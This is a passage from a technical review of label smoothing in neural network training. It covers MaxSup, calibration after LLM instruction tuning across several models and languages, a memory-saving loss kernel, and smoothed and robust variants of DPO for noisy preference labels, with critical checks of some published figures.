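The averages over repeated runs are stronger evidence for MaxSup. With an ε that rose during training, DeiT-Small reached 76.08% with smoothing and 76.49% with MaxSup, and a ResNet-50 reached 76.91% with smoothing and 77.69% with MaxSup. Both differences are well above the reported variation. For a ResNet-18 with a shorter training schedule, the difference was again only 0.21 points, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.13.

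The reported standard deviations need some caution too. For plain training, smoothing and MaxSup on four convolutional networks, 11 of the 12 standard deviations are identical to two decimals under the longer and shorter schedules. Independent runs would be very unlikely to produce so many matches.

*MaxSup* does not report risk at different levels of coverage, so it is unclear whether the new penalty helps a network detect its own errors. The paper reports that the penalty preserves more variation within each class than smoothing does. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the penalty gave a slightly lower ECE than smoothing (0.145 against 0.158) and about the same error rate.

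MaxSup would not remove the probability that smoothing gives to implausible tokens. Setting the average gradient to zero shows that every class except the top one gets qₖ + ε/K, and all of the added probability comes from the top class. For tokens A, B and C with true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a vocabulary of 32,000 and ε = 0.1, the optimum is about 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The other tokens share 0.1, as under ordinary smoothing. If the two most likely tokens differ by less than ε, MaxSup makes them equal at the optimum. True probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 would both become 0.425, whereas ordinary smoothing would preserve their order.

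## 2023 to 2026: smoothing in the fine-tuning of large language models

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers or translation models. Large language models are trained in more stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict ordinary text. Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, then trains it on example requests with good answers, and preference training uses pairs of answers ranked by people or other models. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, call label smoothing a standard technique in preference training. Developers had not widely adopted it for instruction tuning by 2025, according to *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*.

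Neither paper establishes whether developers smooth the targets in pretraining. They have plausible reasons not to, since smoothing worsens the best achievable perplexity and pretraining uses so much text that there is usually less overfitting to reduce. The experiments below start from models pretrained by other developers and change the loss only during fine-tuning.

### Calibration after instruction tuning

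In instruction tuning, the loss covers only the tokens of the answer. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng) compared several open models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and found that the tuning made them overconfident. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less varied, but it does not test this directly.

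They then tuned three models on three sets of instructions, with hard targets and with ε = 0.1. The table gives the results on MMLU:

| Instructions | Model | ECE, hard targets | ECE, ε = 0.1 | Accuracy, hard targets | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral-7B | 0.134 | 0.094 | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| Alpaca | LLaMA3-8B | 0.113 | 0.073 | 63.8% | 63.6% |
| Alpaca | Gemma2-2B | 0.343 | 0.125 | 52.8% | 53.2% |
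| Tulu3 | Mistral-7B | 0.096 | 0.028 | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Tulu3 | LLaMA3-8B | 0.050 | 0.012 | 65.1% | 64.6% |
| Tulu3 | Gemma2-2B | 0.341 | 0.020 | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| OpenHermes | Mistral-7B | 0.071 | 0.014 | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| OpenHermes | LLaMA3-8B | 0.038 | 0.016 | 65.4% | 64.6% |
| OpenHermes | Gemma2-2B | 0.353 | 0.016 | 54.1% | 54.2% |

Smoothing lowered the ECE in every row and in every comparison on two other multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. Accuracy never changed by more than 1.1 percentage points.

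Some of the published figures may be unreliable. After tuning on Alpaca, Mistral-7B and Gemma2-2B have identical results for all six HellaSwag values, probably because of a copying error. The paper also reports a root mean square calibration error, which cannot be lower than the ECE when both use the same bins. Yet for Gemma2-2B tuned on Tulu3 with hard targets, it is 0.177 and the ECE is 0.341, so the researchers must have calculated the two measures differently. Both measures improved with smoothing throughout.

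### Other languages

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, repeated the experiment on translated questions. GlobalMMLU has the same questions in 42 languages, with four options each, and MMLU-ProX covers 29 languages, with up to ten options. The table gives the average ECE for models tuned on OpenHermes:

| Test | Model | Before tuning | Tuned, hard targets | Tuned, ε = 0.1 |
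|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalMMLU | Gemma2-2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| GlobalMMLU | Mistral-7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 |
| GlobalMMLU | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| MMLU-ProX | Gemma2-2B | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.087 |
| MMLU-ProX | Mistral-7B | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.113 |
| MMLU-ProX | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.153 |

On GlobalMMLU, smoothing removed most of the harm from instruction tuning, including in languages missing from the tuning data. For Yoruba, tuning with hard targets raised confidence without raising accuracy, and smoothing visibly reduced the excess confidence.

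The results on MMLU-ProX are weaker. Gemma2-2B still had twice its original calibration error after smoothed tuning. Mistral-7B was badly calibrated from the start and improved even with hard targets, so instruction tuning does not always worsen calibration. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, smoothing lowered the ECE by only 0.006 with OpenHermes and by 0.015 with Tulu3.

The LLaMA figures on MMLU-ProX also conflict with one another. Huang and colleagues report an average entropy of 0.435 and an accuracy of 25.9% for the model tuned with hard targets on OpenHermes. A distribution's entropy is at least −ln of its highest probability, so an average entropy of 0.435 implies an average confidence of at least 0.65, or more if they measured entropy in bits. If both figures describe the same predictions, the ECE must be at least 0.39, not the reported 0.159. Accuracy also rose from 25.9% to 35.0% with smoothing,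 a jump unlike any other in the results. The small improvement in this row is therefore poor evidence either way.

### Probabilities over a few answer options

In these tests, Huang and colleagues calculated how likely the model was to produce each answer option, without having it write anything, and rescaled these probabilities to sum to one. The rescaling discards all the probability that the model gave to other text.

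Suppose the answer is one of four tokens with true probabilities of 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens. A model that minimizes the smoothed loss with ε = 0.1 gives the four probabilities of about 0.855, 0.027, 0.009 and 0.009, and the other tokens share the remaining 0.1. Rescaling these four to sum to 1 restores the original values almost exactly. Smoothing also has little effect when longer options are compared by perplexity, because it raises the perplexity of every likely option by about the same factor.

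A perfect fit to the smoothed targets would therefore barely change the measured confidence. The large improvements must come from how smoothing affects a network that fits imperfectly, probably by limiting its logit gaps, as it does in image classifiers.

The discarded probability matters when a model generates text, because sampling can draw stray tokens from it. Fine-tuning is often short, so it may not bring a model close to the smoothed optimum. But the two calibration studies do not measure the probability in the tail, the length of generated answers or the probability of EOS, which smoothing had affected in translation.

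### Can a small model be overconfident?

In the Llama 3 family, Huang, Lu and Zeng found that smoothing clearly improved calibration at 8 billion parameters but helped much less at 3 billion and 1 billion. They explain the difference with a lower bound on entropy, which limits how concentrated a model's predictions can be.

The model's hidden size, D, is the length of the internal vector that the last layer multiplies by a matrix to get the logits. If no entry of the vector exceeds σₕ in size, and the matrix stretches no vector by more than a factor of σ꜀, then the length of the logit vector is at most ρ√D, where ρ = σₕσ꜀. Within this limit, the most concentrated prediction has one high logit and V − 1 equal lower ones, separated by the gap

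g = ρ√(DV/(V − 1))

For a large vocabulary, g is almost exactly ρ√D. The entropy H of any prediction then satisfies

H ≥ ln(1 + (V − 1)e⁻ᵍ) + g(V − 1)e⁻ᵍ / (1 + (V − 1)e⁻ᵍ)

The top token's probability is at most 1/(1 + (V − 1)e⁻ᵍ), where V is the vocabulary size. If the gap g = ρ√D is 12, this limit is 0.84 with 32,000 tokens but only 0.39 with 256,000. Doubling the hidden size D while keeping ρ fixed would raise g to 17 and the limit for 256,000 tokens to 0.99. Huang, Lu and Zeng conclude that small models with large vocabularies cannot easily become overconfident, so smoothing has nothing to correct.

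The bound is valid, but it does not explain the multiple-choice results well because it limits confidence over the whole vocabulary. If the test rescales the probabilities of four options, as in the multilingual study, a logit gap of 12 between one option and the other three gives a confidence of 0.99998, whatever the vocabulary size. The bound also depends on ρ, which differs between models, so hidden size and vocabulary size alone do not determine how confident a model can be.

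Gemma2-2B is an exception. With hard targets, it was by far the most overconfident model in the table, although its vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and hidden size of only 2,304 should have made it one of the least able to become overconfident. The paper attributes this to logit soft-capping, which Gemma 2 models use to keep logits from growing very large, and states that soft-capping reduces the lower bound on entropy.

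That does not follow from the theorem. A soft cap replaces each logit z with a value such as c·tanh(z/c), where c is the cap, and this value is never larger in magnitude than z. With a cap of 30, for example, a logit of 20 becomes 17.5 and a logit of 0 stays at 0. Capping therefore cannot lengthen the logit vector, so it cannot lower the minimum entropy. Similarly, the paper notes that using temperature to divide the logits by a number above 1 raises this minimum. A network could learn larger logits to compensate for the cap, but this would at most undo the restriction. Gemma2-2B's overconfidence remains unexplained.

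### The memory cost of the extra term

Large vocabularies also cause a practical problem. For one position, the smoothed loss is

ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − (1 − ε)z(label) − (ε/V) Σⱼ zⱼ

Plain cross-entropy, with ε = 0, lacks the last term. Its first term depends on every logit, but a program can calculate that term in blocks, adding each block to a running total and then discarding its logits. Some memory-saving programs did this and kept only the running total and the label's logit, so they could not supply the plain sum of all the logits, which smoothing needs.

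Ordinary code stores the whole table of logits instead. For 8,192 positions and 256,000 tokens, that is 2.1 billion numbers, or about 4,000 MB at two bytes each, and calculating the loss and its gradients requires several tables of this size. Huang, Lu and Zeng wrote a kernel, a small program for graphics processors, that works in blocks and keeps a second running total for the sum of the logits. To obtain the gradients, it calculates the blocks again rather than storing them. The table gives peak memory and time for the loss and gradients together:

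| Method | Memory, with smoothing | Time, with smoothing | Memory, without | Time, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch | 28,000 MB | 104.9 ms | 28,000 MB | 96.0 ms |
| Compiled PyTorch | 16,000 MB | 62.3 ms | 8,000 MB | 55.0 ms |
| Liger Kernels | 5,349 MB | 155.0 ms | 5,349 MB | 154.8 ms |
| New kernel | 1,164 MB | 72.9 ms | 1,164 MB | 72.9 ms |

The new kernel uses 93% less memory than compiled PyTorch but takes 17% longer. Nearly all of the remaining memory, 1,161 MB, holds the gradients, which every method must store. With this kernel, smoothing uses no more memory than plain cross-entropy. In test runs, models trained with the kernel had practically the same loss curves as models trained with PyTorch's function.

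### Answers that the model writes

In an experiment closer to ordinary use, Zhu, An and colleagues (October 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to call software tools, which means writing the right function name and arguments in a fixed format. Their paper, *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reports results for five values of ε from 0.03 to 0.20. The best value improved accuracy by about three percentage points over hard targets, and some values lowered it. Most of the paper's tool-use scores are close to multiples of 1/97, which suggests that the test had only 97 requests. If so, the improvement was about three more correct answers, too few to establish a benefit.

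The paper's own method gained more, from 60.8% to 66.3%. It replaces the hard target with the predictions the model makes when its prompt includes the correct answer. Where these predictions were uncertain, the alternatives made sense in context, such as "weight" for "mass" or "create" for "get", and uniform smoothing cannot favour such alternatives.

At those positions, the model trained on hard targets gave the reference token an average probability of 0.94 and the original model's five most probable tokens a total of 0.05. With the new method, the figures were 0.86 and 0.10. Both methods left the reference token less than certain, so the difference that matters may be which tokens receive the remaining probability. On news questions, penalizing departures from the original model's predictions did not improve learning, and a strong penalty made it much worse, which suggests that staying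 close to the original model is also not enough.

*SED-SFT* (2026) raises a related objection to encouraging variety at every token position. Conjunctions, structural tokens and fixed terms have few suitable alternatives, and encouraging variety there may reduce accuracy. Uniform smoothing treats these positions like all others, so in a tool call it would train the model to give some probability to wrong brackets and misspelled function names.

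The tool-use test used greedy decoding, under which most effects of a heavier tail do not appear, and the smoothing comparison reports only accuracy. The comparison therefore does not show whether smoothing changes the length of answers or makes randomly sampled answers worse. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites experiments by Yuan and colleagues in which label smoothing did not help large language models generalize more broadly.

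### Preference training as a choice between two classes

Each example in preference training is a prompt with two answers, one of which an annotator preferred. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the model on these pairs without first building a separate model to score answers. For each answer, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's current probability and its probability before this training began. If h is this value for the preferred answer minus the value for the rejected one, the loss is

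−ln σ(βh), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ)

and β is a constant that the developer chooses. The expression σ(βh) serves as the predicted probability that an annotator would choose the preferred answer. This is a softmax over two classes whose logits differ by βh. As with any hard target, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, describe a smoothed version from 2023 called conservative DPO:

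−(1 − ε) ln σ(βh) − ε ln σ(−βh)

The preferred answer has a target of 1 − ε and the rejected one a target of ε, so here ε follows fairseq's convention. The loss on a pair is lowest at the gap

βh = ln((1 − ε)/ε)

which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1, 1.4 for ε = 0.2 and 0.4 for ε = 0.4. These gaps still allow large changes. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, h is 22, so training can make the preferred answer about 3.5 billion times as likely, relative to the rejected one, as it was before. Spread over 200 tokens, this is a change of only 0.11 in log probability per token.

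Conservative DPO limits how far training separates the two answers, which can leave the rejected one more likely than it would be under plain DPO. Since the two classes are complete answers, it does not give probability to random tokens or keep EOS above a minimum probability.

### Correcting for wrong preference labels

Developers smooth preference labels mainly because annotators make mistakes and disagree, but mistakes already soften the average label. If everyone really prefers the first answer and 10% of the labels are reversed by accident, plain DPO has an average target of 0.9 and a best gap of 2.2. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the target again, to 0.82, and the gap to 1.5. With 40% of the labels reversed and ε = 0.4, the target is 0.52 and the gap is only 0.08, so the model would learn almost no preference.

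Chowdhury and colleagues therefore propose robust DPO, which subtracts the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it:

[−(1 − ε) ln σ(βh) + ε ln σ(−βh)] / (1 − 2ε)

For ε = 0.1, the targets are 1.125 for the answer labelled as better and −0.125 for the other. When one label in ten is wrong, the better answer's target averages 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, the correct hard target. Robust DPO is thus label smoothing with a negative smoothing parameter, which Wei and colleagues had tried for noisy image labels.

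The methods differ in how strongly a descent step separates the two answers. The table gives this strength for ε = 0.1:

| Predicted probability of the labelled answer | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.09 | 0.135 |

Conservative DPO stops pushing the answers apart at 0.90 and pulls them back together beyond it. Robust DPO never stops pushing them apart, because its strength stays above 0.125, so it has no finite target gap on a single pair. When a label is wrong, it also pushes harder than plain DPO in the wrong direction. The method relies on correct labels for similar prompts to outweigh the errors. In theory, it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many examples as plain DPO with clean labels, which is 1.6 times for ε = 0.1 and 25 times for ε = 0.4.

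Chowdhury and colleagues tested the methods on two tasks. In the first, they trained GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews from a set of preferences, 40% of which they had reversed, and scored the results with a separate classifier. They also tried each loss in an older approach that trains a reward model on the preferences and then uses reinforcement learning. In the second task, dialogue, they measured how much training improved a model's win rate against the preferred answers in the dataset, using other language models as judges.

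| Test | Plain | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DPO, average score | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Film reviews, reward model, average score | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Dialogue, GPT-2 large, improvement | 22.2% | 18.3% | 24.3% |
| Dialogue, Llama-2-7B, improvement | 45.8% | 39.2% | 51.2% |

Conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO in all three comparisons, though the same smoothing helped in reward model training. Robust training did best throughout, and on film reviews robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as plain DPO with clean labels. The dialogue comparison is somewhat biased towards robust DPO, because the researchers chose ε = 0.1 based on robust DPO's results and then used the same value for conservative DPO. They do not report repeated training runs.

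A single ε may also be too crude, since some preferences are obvious and others nearly arbitrary. Huang, Sharma and Mao treat the choice as a trade-off. Without smoothing, the gradient is right on average but varies with each annotator's choice. At ε = 0.5, it no longer depends on the label at all. If a share q of annotators would prefer the first answer, the expected squared error of the gradient is smallest at

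ε = 2q(1 − q)

This is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.18 when 90% do and 0.5 when opinion is evenly split. Since q is unknown for most pairs, their method groups pairs by the model's predicted probability and sets ε to the share of labels in the group that contradict the prediction. They report competitive results on models with 7 and 15 billion parameters. The method does not remove the bias completely, since at the optimum an answer that 90% of annotators prefer has a predicted probability of only 0.82.

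Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, penalizing overconfidence only where the preference signal is weak. They report that this makes training more robust to noisy preferences than existing versions of DPO.
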